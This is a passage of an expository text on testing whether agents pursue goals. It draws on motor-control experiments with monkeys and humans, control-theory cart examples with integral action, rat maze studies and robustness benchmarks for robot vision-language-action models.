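Bizzi, Accornero and colleagues (1984), in *Posture control and trajectory formation during arm movement*, tested a more detailed version of this idea in intact and deafferented monkeys, in part by holding the forearm. If the ratio of the two muscles' tensions sets the desired position, movement from one equilibrium to the next should depend only on how long the muscles take to contract and on the mechanics of the arm. According to Lackner and DiZio (1994), in *Rapid Adaptation to Coriolis Force Perturbations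 of Arm Trajectory*, a deafferented arm in these experiments still returned to the target after outside forces briefly carried it past.

On this reading, the arm is a passive attractor, and the nervous system can move its resting point. The monkey had a goal, since it was working for a reward and pointed to wherever the target was. But the evidence for that goal is the monkey's choice of resting point, and the arm would have returned to that point after a push whether or not the monkey noticed the push.

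Robots often have a similar division of labour. Many networks output joint angles, and a simple circuit in each joint drives the motor to the commanded angle and holds it there. If the tester shoves such a robot, the joints return to their commanded angles even if the network doesn't respond to the shove. A tester who skips the replay run could easily credit the network with the recovery.

The monkey experiments may not have eliminated all sensory feedback. Lackner and DiZio point out that some useful signals may still have reached the spinal cord through the nerve roots that the surgeons left intact. A push on the arm also shifts the animal's weight, which it could feel through its trunk and buttocks. Polit and Bizzi themselves thought that feedback plays a major role in updating and adjusting the learned commands.

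### The equilibrium-point hypothesis

The claim that the nervous system moves a limb by shifting the limb's equilibrium became known as the equilibrium-point hypothesis. It is attractive because, as Lackner and DiZio explain, a nervous system that works this way doesn't need to account for the limb's mass or for temporary forces during the movement, since neither affects where the limb finally settles. In later versions, the equilibrium shifts gradually through a series of resting points instead of in a single jump, and the arm trails behind it and catches up at the end.

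Feldman had introduced the hypothesis in the 1960s, and his version works differently from the spring account of the deafferented monkeys. Mangalam and Stergiou (2026), in *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited*, set out its equations. The brain specifies a threshold length λ (lambda) for each muscle, and the muscle becomes active only when it is longer than an adjusted threshold:

λ* = λ − μv + p + ε(t)

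A = max(l − λ*, 0)

Here l is the muscle's length, v is its velocity, p is a bias, ε(t) is noise, and μ sets how strongly velocity shifts the threshold. A is now the muscle's activation. If the last three terms of the first equation are zero, λ is 10 centimetres and the muscle is 12 centimetres long, its activation is 2. If a push then stretches the muscle to 13 centimetres, activation rises to 3 and the muscle pulls back harder. The brain moves the limb by changing λ.

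This version relies on reflexes, which use sense organs in the muscle to register its length. Feldman's muscle is therefore a controller, with the threshold λ as its reference value and l − λ* as the error signal that drives it. The deafferented arm had lost these reflexes, leaving only the springiness of its active muscles. Both mechanisms bring the arm back after a brief push, and supporters of the hypothesis have cited both kinds of return as evidence for it.

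### Forces that vanish at the end of a movement

If the arm settles wherever its muscles balance, a force that is present only during the movement should leave the end of the movement almost unchanged. Lackner and DiZio tested this with a force that nobody has to apply by touch. They seated people at the centre of an enclosed room, 6.7 metres across, that turned anticlockwise at ten revolutions per minute. When a person in a turning room reaches forward, a Coriolis force deflects the arm sideways, in this case to the right. For a straight reach outwards from the centre, its size is

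force = 2 × mass × rotation rate × speed

The Coriolis force on the arm is zero before the arm moves and after it stops. A fast reach in the experiment covered 35 centimetres in about 0.4 seconds, an average of roughly 0.9 metres per second, and the room turned at about 1.05 radians per second. The sideways acceleration therefore averaged about 1.8 metres per second squared, a little under a fifth of gravity. Earlier experimenters had pushed the arm by contact, and Lackner and DiZio suspected that people felt the contact and steered against it, even when told not to resist.

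Each person made 40 reaches before the room rotated, 40 during the rotation and 40 afterwards. The experimenters waited a minute after the room reached full speed to let the balance organs settle. Participants sat in darkness and reached for a light that went out as they lifted their finger. The target lay beneath a smooth surface, so they could not see or feel whether they had hit it. Eleven people reached slowly, taking about 0.7 seconds, and thirteen reached fast.

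The first reaches in the turning room curved to the right and ended to the right of the target. An equilibrium-point model can allow for a small final error, because muscles behave differently under loading and unloading, but these errors were clearly larger. Friction between finger and surface might have stopped the arm from sliding to its resting point, so Lackner and DiZio had fourteen more people point about an inch above the surface. This group's first reaches also missed the target.

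With practice, the people who touched the surface again made straight, accurate reaches. Those who pointed in the air straightened their paths but recovered only part of their accuracy. Measuring only the final error would have missed most of their recovery. When the room stopped, both groups briefly erred in the opposite direction. The force was no longer there to provoke a response, so these after-effects suggest that people had built an allowance for the expected force into their motor commands.

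Lackner and DiZio concluded that the nervous system continuously monitors both the path and the endpoint of a movement by comparing sensory feedback from the limb with the commands sent to it.

Hinder (2003), in *Adaptive Control of Goal-Oriented Human Arm Movement*, used a motor to help people bend the wrist towards a target. The help was proportional to the speed of the wrist, so it fell to zero as the wrist stopped and could not shift the point where the muscles balance. Once people had learned the movement, the motor occasionally gave less help than usual, and on those trials they stopped short of the target. Hinder and Milner, in *Investigating schemes for control of human movement*, favour the explanation that people form an internal dynamics model, a learned prediction of the forces that a movement will meet. If so, people count on the motor's usual help when they command their muscles,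 and the wrist stops short when the motor helps less.

Both results are evidence against the idea that the arm just springs to its equilibrium. They are also hard to explain with a simple controller, because one that sensed the hand's position accurately would have removed the remaining error. But these people clearly had a goal, so a learned agent that misses after a brief disturbance may have one too. Before concluding that it has no target, the tester should check what it could sense and which forces it had learned to expect.

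### Replies and a reassessment

Defenders of the hypothesis replied that people can learn to adjust the equilibrium itself. Gribble and Ostry (2000), in *Compensation for loads during arm movements using equilibrium-point control*, built an equilibrium-point model that adapts to movement-dependent loads. This answers the argument that adaptation is impossible without a model of the forces, but it does not address the first reach in the turning room, which missed before anyone had adapted. A defender could say that people shifted their equilibrium when they felt the arm go astray, and that may be true. But if any miss can count as a shifted equilibrium, the hypothesis no longer predicts where the arm will end up.

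Another dispute concerned the equilibrium's route during a movement. Critics gave people's arms small pushes, fitted a model of a mass on a damped spring to the responses, and calculated where the equilibrium must have been at each moment. The calculated routes were complicated, which undermined the claim that the brain's commands are simple. *Equilibrium Point Control Cannot be Refuted by Experimental Reconstruction* rejects this argument, and other defenders have blamed the complexity on the critics' simplified models of how muscles produce force. The same problem applies to tests on robots. The response to a push depends on the body as well as the commands, so testers with a poor model of the body will infer the wrong commands.

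Mangalam and Stergiou are much more critical of the hypothesis. They accept that it helped researchers study posture and movement together, and that it works fairly well for slow movements of a single joint under limited disturbances. But they object that real muscles do not switch on at a sharp threshold, and that muscle force depends on length and speed in complicated ways. The nervous system also changes the strength of reflexes to suit the task. In studies with loads and obstacles, people make flexible corrections that depend on what they are trying to do, which a limb settling passively into a fixed resting state would not make. Feldman, Latash and colleagues are still developing the hypothesis.

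Mangalam and Stergiou mainly object that nobody has explained how the brain chooses λ. Reaching around a cup requires finding suitable joint angles, planning a route and adjusting both as conditions change, and the hypothesis doesn't specify the mechanism that does this. The objection is fair if the hypothesis is offered as a complete theory of movement. However, they acknowledge that any theory has to solve these problems, and they raise the same objection to theories that rely on internal models. The objection also doesn't show that the limb lacks a reference value, since a system can compare a measurement with a reference value however that value was chosen, as a thermostat does.

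### Pushing a simulated arm

In *MotorNet, a Python toolbox for controlling differentiable biomechanical effectors*, Codol, Michaels and colleagues (2024) pushed a simulated arm controlled by a trained network in almost the same way as the experimenters pushed the monkeys. The arm had two joints and six muscles, and the network had 110 recurrent units, which carry information from one moment to the next. The network received muscle lengths and velocities, along with visual feedback of the hand's position delayed by 50 milliseconds. During training, it had to wait for a signal and then reach from random starting positions to random targets. Half of the trials included a 100-millisecond push in a random direction, with a force of up to 4 newtons, or up to 8 newtons on trials with no signal to move, when the arm had to stay still.

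In the tests, the network reached for eight targets 10 centimetres away, and the researchers pushed the hand sideways shortly after the movement began. They used forces of 3 newtons, which was within the training range, and 6 newtons, which was outside it. The arm reached the target and stabilised in every case. When the arm only had to hold its position, it also returned there after pushes of 6 and 12 newtons from four directions, although it oscillated after some of the strongest pushes.

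These results are good evidence of persistence, but the strongest pushes exceeded the training range by only 50%. The network had also practised from starting positions all over the arm's range, so a push of unfamiliar strength may have left the hand in a familiar place, though perhaps moving at an unfamiliar speed. The equivalent for the cart would be a hard shove that still leaves it between 0 and 10. The tester should record both how hard the push was and where it took the agent.

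The mechanics of the arm's muscles could explain part of the recovery, as in the monkeys. Codol and colleagues ran the arm with no commands for 200 milliseconds from 441 positions. It hardly drifted near the middle of its range but drifted more towards the edges, where the muscles were overstretched. Passive stretch can therefore explain little of a recovery near the middle. This check does not cover the springiness of active muscles, because that disappears when the commands are zero, and the monkeys may have relied on it. Replaying the commands from an undisturbed reach during a push would show how much this springiness contributes.

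There is direct evidence that the network contributed too. In one upward reach with a push of 6 newtons, muscle activation matched the undisturbed reach until shortly after the push and then diverged. Some muscles responded quickly, while others changed late or not at all. In this simulation, activation follows the network's commands, so the commands must have changed in response to the push. This rules out both a script and an arm that recovers by its mechanics alone under unchanged commands. It does not show that the network compares the hand's position with a target, because a sufficiently complete table of habits would also change its commands.

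Codol and colleagues also trained an identical network without any pushes. It coped fairly well when they pushed it during a reach, even at 6 newtons, but was much worse at holding its position. A network can therefore acquire some persistence just from learning to reach with feedback. If the researchers had pushed the two networks only during reaches, they would have seen little difference between them.

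### Moving the target of a spiking network

The tester can also leave the agent alone and move its target. Huebotter, Lanillos and colleagues (2025), in *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning*, trained a network to steer a simulated robot arm with six joints. The network's units communicate by brief pulses, or spikes, somewhat like nerve cells. A second network learned to predict how the arm would move, and the researchers used its predictions to train the first to reduce the distance between the hand and the target. After training, the first network steered the arm without the second.

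The researchers moved the target whenever the hand came within 12.3 centimetres of it, which happened several times in a four-second run. The arm turned towards each new position and typically reached it within a few control steps, without any change to the network's weights. The researchers show three example runs but give no success rate. They infer that the network was using a "reactive feedback strategy" and had not merely memorised a fixed path.

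The first part of the inference is sound, because a single memorised path cannot lead to several new targets, but the second part does not follow from the test. A cart could read its position and target only when the target changes, then play a stored series of moves without checking either again. At position 10, with a new target of 20, it would move 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and arrive. This cart would pass every target shift in the experiment, particularly since each shift came when the previous reach was essentially complete.

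Pushing the cart in the middle of the reach would show whether it is replaying stored moves or being steered by a controller. After the first move, the cart is at 15. If the tester moves it back to 9, the remaining stored moves add up to 5, so it ends at 14. It misses the target at 20 by 6, the length of the push. The controller would move the cart from 9 to 14.5, then to 17.25, and on to 20.

The design of Huebotter and colleagues' network supports their conclusion better than the test does. The steering network receives the arm's current state and the target at every step. It has no recurrent connections, so apart from the fading electrical charge in its units, it has nowhere to keep a stored sequence or its place in one. Its commands therefore almost certainly depend on the arm's current state, which makes it a feedback system. This doesn't establish that it compares the state with the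 target, since a complete table of habits would work equally well. Because the researchers supply the target as an input, the test also can't show whether a network can hold a reference value of its own.

A stronger version of the experiment would keep the target still and, midway through a reach, push the arm into positions it never occupied in training. Using unfamiliar combinations of arm position and target would also help, because a table is most likely to have gaps there.

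## Applying a disturbance that does not stop

An agent under a lasting disturbance, such as a steady wind or a weight hung on its arm, can hold the outcome only if it keeps producing extra action to offset the load. The tester can measure how much of the load the agent cancels, then remove the load to see whether the agent still returns to the old outcome or has drifted to a new one.

### Running the test

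1. Let the agent settle without any load, and record where it settles.
2. Apply a constant load and leave it on.
3. Wait until the agent stops moving, or until it moves at a constant rate. Record its position and its rate.
4. Remove the load, then record the path and the final position.

A replay of the commands from an unloaded run shows how far the load alone would carry the agent.

The load must be small enough for the motors to counteract. Suppose a load pushes the cart back by 1 at every step, and the cart's motor can move it forward by at most 0.8 per step. The cart then slips back by 0.2 per step, however good its controller is. A tester could wrongly conclude that the agent has given up its target of 10, even though the cart returns there once the tester removes the load.

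### A cart on a moving belt

The cart starts at 10 on a belt that carries it back by 1 at each step, so its next position is x + u − 1. The controller still uses u = 0.5(10 − x). The cart moves to 9, 8.5, 8.25 and on towards 8, where the controller's move of 1 offsets the drift. The cart cannot settle at 10 because the controller's move there would be zero.

The distance that remains is a *steady error*. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) gives the example of a robot climbing a slope, which needs a constant driving force. A controller that responds only to the current error produces that force only while there is an error, so the robot climbs more slowly than its reference speed.

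For the cart, the steady error is the drift divided by the multiplier, 1/0.5 = 2. Raising the multiplier to 1 would reduce the error to 1, but the cart swings out of control if the multiplier exceeds 2, so the steady error is always at least half a unit.

Engineers remove the steady error with *integral action*, which adds up past errors. Let s be the running total of 10 − x since the drift began, including the present step, and let

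u = 0.5(10 − x) + 0.1s

The cart now drops to about 8.5, then reverses and is within 0.1 of 10 after 14 steps. The total s grows until it reaches 10. At that point 0.1s provides the whole move of 1, and no error remains.

When the belt stops, the total is still 10, so the cart keeps moving forward. It overshoots to about 11.5 before the errors on the other side of the target bring the total back to zero. The plain controller rises from 8 to 10 without overshooting. An overshoot on release therefore suggests that the agent has stored something about the load, although a heavy body or a delayed sensor can also cause one.

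A script that has finished its moves drifts back 1 per step while the belt runs, and stays where it is when the belt stops. A spring settles at 8 while the belt runs and returns to 10 when it stops, as the plain controller does.

### Which side gives way

Now consider a system with an expected position, m, which acts to bring the cart to m but also adjusts m to fit where the cart is. At each step, m moves 0.2 of the way towards x, and

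u = 0.5(m − x)

Both m and x start at 10. If nothing disturbs the cart, it stays at 10, like the controller's cart. If the tester pushes it back by 1, it returns to about 9.7, which could easily be mistaken for a full recovery in a noisy experiment.

On the moving belt, the cart soon trails m by about 1.43. Because m keeps following the cart, both fall by about 0.29 per step. After 20 steps, the cart is at 3.3 and m is at 4.7. When the belt stops, they meet at 4.3 and stay there.

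| System | After 20 steps of drift | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | 8 | Returns to 10 |
| Controller with integral action | 10 | Overshoots to 11.5, then returns to 10 |
| Spring | 8 | Returns to 10 |
| Finished script | −10 | Stays at −10 |
| Yielding expectation | 3.3 | Settles at 4.3 |

In both the controller and the yielding system, a difference between an internal value and the sensed position drives the movement. The controller can reduce this difference only by moving the cart, while the yielding system can also change what it expects. The test shows whether a system moves the cart or changes its expectation, and active inference allows either.

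The yielding system is a constructed example, and its two arbitrary rates determine how long the tester has to wait. If m moved only 0.01 of the way towards x at each step, the cart would be at 7.7 after 20 steps and would return to 9.6 on release, much like the controller's cart. After 200 steps of drift, it would have sunk to 4.2.

A symmetric sensorimotor model could yield in this way if its training recordings showed carts at rest in many places, because its best evidence of where this cart rests would then be where the cart has recently been. But if every recorded cart came to rest at 10, the model might learn a fixed rule and return to 10 as the controller does. Returning after release is therefore good evidence that the agent's target or expectation stayed fixed, but it doesn't show which of the two the agent has. Yielding also doesn't prove that an agent has no goal, since people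 under a heavy load often accept less than they first aimed for.

### The internal model principle

According to the *internal model principle*, which the control theorists Francis and Wonham set out in 1976, a system that compensates completely for a lasting load must, under certain conditions, have a model in its feedback path that can generate the disturbance signal. *Physical AI* gives these conditions. The closed loop must be stable, and the regulation problem must have a solution. The system must also cancel the disturbance exactly in the long run, and must still do so after small changes in the properties of the thing it controls.

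The running total is the simplest such model. When the error is zero, the total holds its value, so it can generate any constant signal and cancel any constant drift. It cannot fully cancel a drift that grows. If the belt speeds up by 0.1 at every step, the total has to grow by 1 at every step to keep up, which requires a constant error of 1, so the cart stays at 9. The controller needs an oscillator with the same frequency to cancel a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular wave. The tester can vary the load in different ways over time to find out which kinds of disturbance an agent can cancel.

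The condition about small changes excludes controllers that cancel the disturbance with a fixed constant. If the designer knows the belt's speed, for example, u = 0.5(10 − x) + 1 keeps the cart at exactly 10 without storing anything. But if the motor weakens by a tenth, this cart settles about 0.2 short, while the cart with integral action still reaches 10. A network that always met the same load in training may have learned such a constant, so the tester should vary both the load and the strength of the motors.

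Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, restate a later version of the principle and examine its assumptions. They divide the world into an environment that produces disturbances, a plant (the thing to be controlled) and a controller. They assume that, from any starting point, the whole system eventually enters a set of target states and stays there. They also assume that the controller then runs open loop, meaning its changes no longer depend on the plant. From these assumptions they prove that, once the system has settled, the controller models the whole system, including itself.

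Concluding that the controller models the environment in particular requires a further assumption, that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. The cart with integral action satisfies this assumption. A drift of −1 corresponds to a total of 10 and a drift of −2 to a total of 20, so an observer can read the drift from the total. Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption hard to motivate in general. They also call the open-loop assumption strong, because a controller that has to stay within a margin around its target despite noise must keep reacting.

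They define a model as a map from the states of one system to those of a simpler one, such that the two change in step. They distinguish this map, which belongs to an outside observer's description, from a mechanism inside the controller. They also prove that any such model can be interpreted as a Bayesian reasoner that updates beliefs about a hidden state. The reasoning is very simple, because the beliefs are sets of possible states without probabilities, and observations don't affect them.

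### Compensating without a separate error signal

The principle doesn't imply that a network must contain a separate error signal to resist lasting loads.

The principle applies only to exact cancellation, and a network without memory can come very close to that. If the cart's controller acts ten times as often, the belt carries the cart back by only 0.1 between moves. With the same multiplier of 0.5, the steady error falls from 2 to 0.2. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) shows more generally that the action of a policy that responds only to the present observation approaches the exact negative of the disturbance as the time between actions shrinks and the multiplier rises in proportion. A small steady error is therefore weak evidence of integral action.

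Even exact cancellation doesn't require a unit that stores the total error. A cart could instead estimate the drift by comparing its present position with the position its last move should have produced. On the belt, this prediction error is −1. The cart subtracts it from its next move:

u = 0.5(10 − x) − prediction error

After the first step of drift, the cart is at 9. It then goes to 9.5, 9.75 and on to 10. The rule can be rearranged so that each move equals the previous move plus half the distance to 10, minus the cart's last displacement. The distances therefore accumulate in the moves, as the principle requires, although nothing in the system keeps a total of past errors. The system still needs the number 10, which a bias can again supply.

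A symmetric sensorimotor model that remembers its last position and last move has enough information to calculate its prediction error. If it has learned to correct its moves for that error, it will hold the cart at 10 under any constant drift, without a separate target variable.

Engineers have also trained controllers that have no separate stage for calculating errors. A speaker at an International Atomic Energy Agency workshop presented one for a tokamak, a ring-shaped device that confines hot plasma with magnets (IAEA, 2023). The network turned about 100 magnetic measurements directly into 19 voltage commands, 10,000 times a second. The slides list "No separate error estimation" as a feature of the design, but the network may still have learned to calculate errors internally.

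Sometimes ordinary code calculates the error before the network receives it. In *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025), a network that flies a four-rotor drone receives 21 input numbers, which include the drone's errors in position, orientation and velocity but not its accumulated error. Such a system has an error signal, but the engineers supplied it.

An agent may also fail to cancel a load for reasons unrelated to its target. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) applies integral action to a network's internal activity and divides the disturbance into two parts. Integral action can cancel the part in directions the control input can reach, but nothing can compensate for the rest. For example, a cart on rails can't correct a sideways drift, so a tester should push it only along the rails.

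### Steady errors in trained policies

Networks trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to earn more reward, often leave a steady error. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid, 2022) attributes this error to limited training time and to the network only approximating the best policy. It also points out that most reinforcement-learning methods favour networks without memory, which cannot accumulate error over time.

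Weber and colleagues trained policies for two simulated tasks: holding the voltage of a power grid while the demand changed, and making the current in an electric motor follow a reference. For each task, they trained 550 plain policies and 550 that had two outputs for each control channel, one that acted directly and one that was summed over time before it acted. They compared the best policies with a conventional controller that had integral action. The steady-state scores, for which zero is perfect, leave out the first part of each period to give the system time to settle.

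| | Grid voltage | Motor current |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | −0.0528 | −0.1236 |
| Policy with a running total | −0.0273 | −0.0473 |
| Conventional controller | −0.0276 | −0.0002 |

The scores use the square root of the error, so a score half as large means roughly a quarter of the error. If the grid error had been constant, the plain policy's score would correspond to an error of about 0.28% of the voltage limit, and the score of the policy with the running total to about 0.07%. The plain policy did worse even though its inputs included the present error and several past measurements.

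However, the running total made training less reliable. On the motor task, the typical policy with a running total scored slightly worse than the typical plain one, although the best was much better. The researchers had tuned the settings only for the grid task.

Other groups give the agent its accumulated error as an input. *Steady state error reduction of reinforcement learning* (Diringer, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) does this for motor control, after noting that steady errors are common with deep reinforcement learning. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Mankowitz, Riedmiller and colleagues, 2023) reports a substantial reduction in the long-term bias of the plasma current. *Adviser-Actor-Critic* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites the tokamak work as an example of this approach, but warns that accumulated-error inputs can cause overshoot and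 oscillation.

Chen and colleagues leave the form of the policy's inputs unchanged and give it a false goal. An outside controller, the "adviser", uses the accumulated error to set this goal. On the moving belt, an adviser could give the cart a goal of 12, and the cart would settle at 10, where half the distance to 12 offsets the drift. When they told a real drone to roll by 5 degrees, it reached that angle only with the adviser. The policy and the adviser maintain the outcome together in such a system, so a tester has to disconnect the adviser to find out what the policy does alone.

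Integral action is not the only way to reduce a steady error. Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, trained a simulated car to keep a set distance from the car in front, changing only the reward:

| Penalty in the reward | Steady error |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.27 m |
| Squared error plus accumulated error, two versions | 0.0073 m and 0.0092 m |
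| Absolute error | 0.0029 m |

None of these policies received the accumulated error as an input. Squaring the error also makes the penalty for small errors tiny. Wang and colleagues divided the error by 15 metres, so a gap of 0.27 metres counts as 0.018, and its square is about 0.0003. A conventional optimiser using the same squared penalty reduced the error to less than a millionth of a metre, so the larger error was avoidable under that penalty, but the learning procedure received only a weak signal to remove it.

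The car in front drove at a constant speed, so there was no load to resist. A policy can therefore miss its reference value without any disturbance, because it learned a slightly wrong one, so the test begins by recording where the agent settles without a load. If a policy settles at 9.8 without the belt and at 7.8 on it, the belt accounts for 2 units of the error and inaccurate learning for 0.2. Doubling the load is a way to check this split, because it doubles the error due to a proportional response but doesn't change the error due to a slightly wrong target.

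### A network that learned to cancel a lasting perturbation

*A neural implementation model of feedback-based motor learning* (Feulner, Perich and colleagues, 2025) studied a lasting perturbation in a network designed to receive an error signal. The network's 400 recurrent units control the velocity of a simulated hand. At each moment, the simulation subtracts the hand's position from where it should be on a straight path to the target, and sends the difference to the network 120 milliseconds later. In the final phase of training, the researchers added brief velocity pulses to most reaches so that the network learned to use the error signal.

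They then rotated the network's movements by 30 degrees. The hand set off in the wrong direction, but curved back and reached the target. The correction began only after the delayed error reached the network. A network trained without the feedback connections missed the targets. In these first reaches, the network corrected its movements online with fixed weights, much like the plain controller on the belt.

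To study learning across reaches, Feulner and colleagues let the network's weights change after each reach. How each connection changed depended on the recent activity of the sending unit and the error input to the receiving unit. The same error signal therefore corrected the current movement and trained the network for the next one. Most trained networks keep these two roles separate. Over many reaches, the hand began to start out in nearly the right direction, which left little to correct during the movement.

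When the researchers removed the rotation, the hand's initial direction at first erred the opposite way, as it did in monkeys performing the same task. This after-effect resembles the overshoot of the cart with integral action, but the network stored its compensation for the disturbance in its weights. The simulation reset the units' activity before every reach, so activity left over from the previous reach can't explain the after-effect. Feedback about the current reach can't explain it either, because the hand set off in the wrong direction before any could arrive.

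Another experiment used a rotation of 45 degrees, the angle between neighbouring targets. After learning, the network responded to the cue for one target by moving the hand towards the next one, so that the rotated result still reached the original target.

Online correction and learning involved many of the same units. In ten simulations, 46% to 60% of the network's units changed their activity in connection with both. Because the researchers supplied the error signal, the experiment doesn't show that a network trained on raw sensations would form its own. But it does show that a tester should hold the weights fixed when measuring online correction. Otherwise, the agent may cancel the load because it has learned to expect it, and the tester could mistake that for feedback during the movement.

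## Changing the starting point and blocking the usual route

A plus-shaped maze has four arms that meet at a crossing. A rat that always starts in the south arm and always finds food in the west arm learns to turn left at the crossing. We can describe this behaviour equally well as going to the food's location or as making a left turn. To distinguish the two, the experimenter starts the rat in the north arm. A left turn now leads east, away from the food, and the rat has to turn right to reach the west arm.

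A rat that turns right reaches the same outcome from a new start by a new route, which is equifinality, while a rat that turns left repeats the actions that used to work. Nudging the rat sideways in the south arm would not have shown the difference, because either kind would still have walked to the crossing and turned left.

### Same place or same turn

*Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) recounts the 1940s dispute that the maze comes from. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought animals learn the layout of their surroundings, while Clark Hull thought they learn links between stimuli and responses. Tolman's laboratory started rats from two opposite arms, and rewarded some for going to the same place each time and others for making the same turn. The rats rewarded for going to the same place learned much faster.

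Blodgett and McCutchan then trained rats from a single start and moved the only landmark, a reflective disc, to the other side of the room. Most of the rats ignored the disc and made their usual turn. Goodman points out that even a rat that followed the disc might only have learned to run towards it, which is also a stimulus-response link. Later experimenters surrounded the maze with many objects and changed the rat's starting point instead.

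Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, found that training can change whether rats go to a familiar place or repeat a familiar turn. After seven days of training from one start, most untreated rats went to the old place when they started from the opposite arm. On a second probe, on day 16, most made the old turn. Ordinary training runs could not have revealed this change, since both strategies lead to the food. Temporarily silencing the hippocampus with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, blocked the rats' early tendency to go to the place.

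The shift does not always occur. Cahill, Vousden and colleagues (2018), in *Knockdown of zif268 in the Posterior Dorsolateral Striatum*, probed 12 rats on the same two days. Eight of the rats switched strategies between the probes, but the two strategies were equally common both times. In another group trained for 21 days, a clear majority used the place strategy. Each probe was a single run, so some of the switches may have been due to chance. A tester can probe a network hundreds of times, using copies saved at different stages of training.

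According to Goodman, rats are more likely to go to the same place in rooms with many visible objects, and to repeat the same turn in bare rooms or under stress. The psychologist Frank Restle concluded that rats use whatever relevant cues they have, and are not by nature either place learners or turn learners. A rat that repeats its turn in a bare room may have had no way to tell where the food was.

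### Running the test

For a learned agent, the test goes as follows:

1. Run the agent many times from its usual start and record its routes.
2. Start it from new places, some of them outside the range it met in training.
3. Go back to the usual start and block the usual route, leaving another one open.
4. Move the target before the run begins.
5. As a control, change only the appearance of the scene, such as the colour of the table, so that the old route still works.

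In every condition, the tester also replays the commands from an ordinary run. If the replay succeeds, the change did not require a new route, so the agent's success is no evidence of equifinality. The tester must check that some route exists, for example by having a person steer the robot.

The first thing to measure is how often the agent succeeds, but its routes are more informative. Two routes are clearly distinct if they pass an obstacle on different sides, while small wobbles along one path don't count as a second route. The length of the agent's path divided by the length of the shortest route still open measures how inefficient a detour is.

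Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup to a coaster 40 centimetres away, and the tester puts a barrier 30 centimetres wide across the middle of the straight path. The shortest route round either end is 50 centimetres. An arm that steers for the end of the barrier from the start travels 50 centimetres, which is 1 times the shortest route. An arm that runs into the middle of the barrier, slides along it and then heads for the coaster travels 20 + 15 + 25 = 60 centimetres, or 1.2 times the shortest route. Both arms reach the coaster, but only the first takes account of the barrier before reaching it.

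A controller that always moves straight towards its target fails when a barrier blocks the way, even though it has a reference value and an error signal. It presses against the barrier, and if it drifts to one side, its next move brings it back to the middle. A policy that has stored a way round a barrier in exactly that spot succeeds. Blocking the route therefore tests whether the agent can find another way to reach its target, which takes more than correcting errors. Changing the starting point or moving the target is a better way to detect a controller, because an agent can pass those tests by heading straight for the target.

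A script fails whenever the task needs a new route, but it passes the appearance control. The behavior of a symmetric sensorimotor model depends on which rule it learned from its recordings, as it does after a push. Here the rule is either "move to the cup" or "move to this spot".

### LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus

Robot researchers have run large tests of this kind on *vision-language-action models*, robot policies that learn to predict actions from camera images and a written instruction. The usual benchmark is LIBERO, which has 130 simulated household tasks for a robot arm, each with 50 human demonstrations. Developers normally report success on four suites of ten tasks each.

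Standard LIBERO does not test equifinality, because a policy can score well by repeating the movements it learned in training. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks use the same instructions, objects and surroundings as its training tasks, and shift the objects by barely visible amounts.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven things about these tasks. Starting the arm in a different pose or moving the target object requires a new route. Adding extra objects requires one only if an object is in the way. Changing the lighting, the background, the wording of the instruction or the image noise does not require a new route. Moving the camera doesn't either, because it alters the whole picture but leaves the arm and the objects where they were.

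The table gives success rates in per cent. The first four rows come from Fei and colleagues, and the last, for a newer model, comes from *RoboSeed* (2026).

| Model | Standard LIBERO | New arm pose | Changed layout | Moved camera | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.1 | 31.6 | 1.1 | 25.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 15.8 | 78.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 4.3 | 80.0 |
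| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 59.7 | 92.4 |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8 | 60.8 | 79.1 | 65.7 | 94.1 |

Every model except OpenVLA lost far more performance from a new arm pose than from a new background. OpenVLA did badly with both. One would expect this if the models had learned particular routes. However, *RoboSeed* cautions that the categories differ in difficulty, so a gap between two categories does not by itself establish a cause.

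The layout column combines moved targets with added objects. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, five of the ten models, including π0 and UniVLA, performed almost as well with added objects but much worse with moved targets. The overall layout score therefore makes π0 look more equifinal than it is.

A script that ignores its cameras would have scored the same after the camera was moved, because its old movements still worked. OpenVLA's score fell to 1.1%, which shows that its movements depend on the camera images. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the camera images with black frames, success fell to almost zero in the models they tested, so these policies are not scripts. They behave more like habits, in which a familiar image triggers the movement the policy has learned to go with it.

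Changing the instruction gave similar evidence. Fei and colleagues kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success dropped to nearly zero, and the arm still tended to reach for the original object. With no instruction at all, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one suite as with the original instruction. This suggests that rewording the instructions had little effect earlier partly because the model was ignoring them.

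### Reaching for an object that is not there

Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, changes the appearance of objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. When they moved an object away from its usual position, the robot arm went to where the object used to be. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle normally stood. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters.

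Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models memorised movements and layouts. The arm could instead have the wrong goal, which is to bring its hand to a certain spot, whatever is there. It should then still reach that spot from a new starting pose. The LIBERO-Plus results make this explanation unlikely for OpenVLA and π0, which mostly failed from new poses even though the object was in its usual place. But success rates don't show where the hand went, so a proper check would measure how close it came to the remembered spot.

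### High scores from replayed routes

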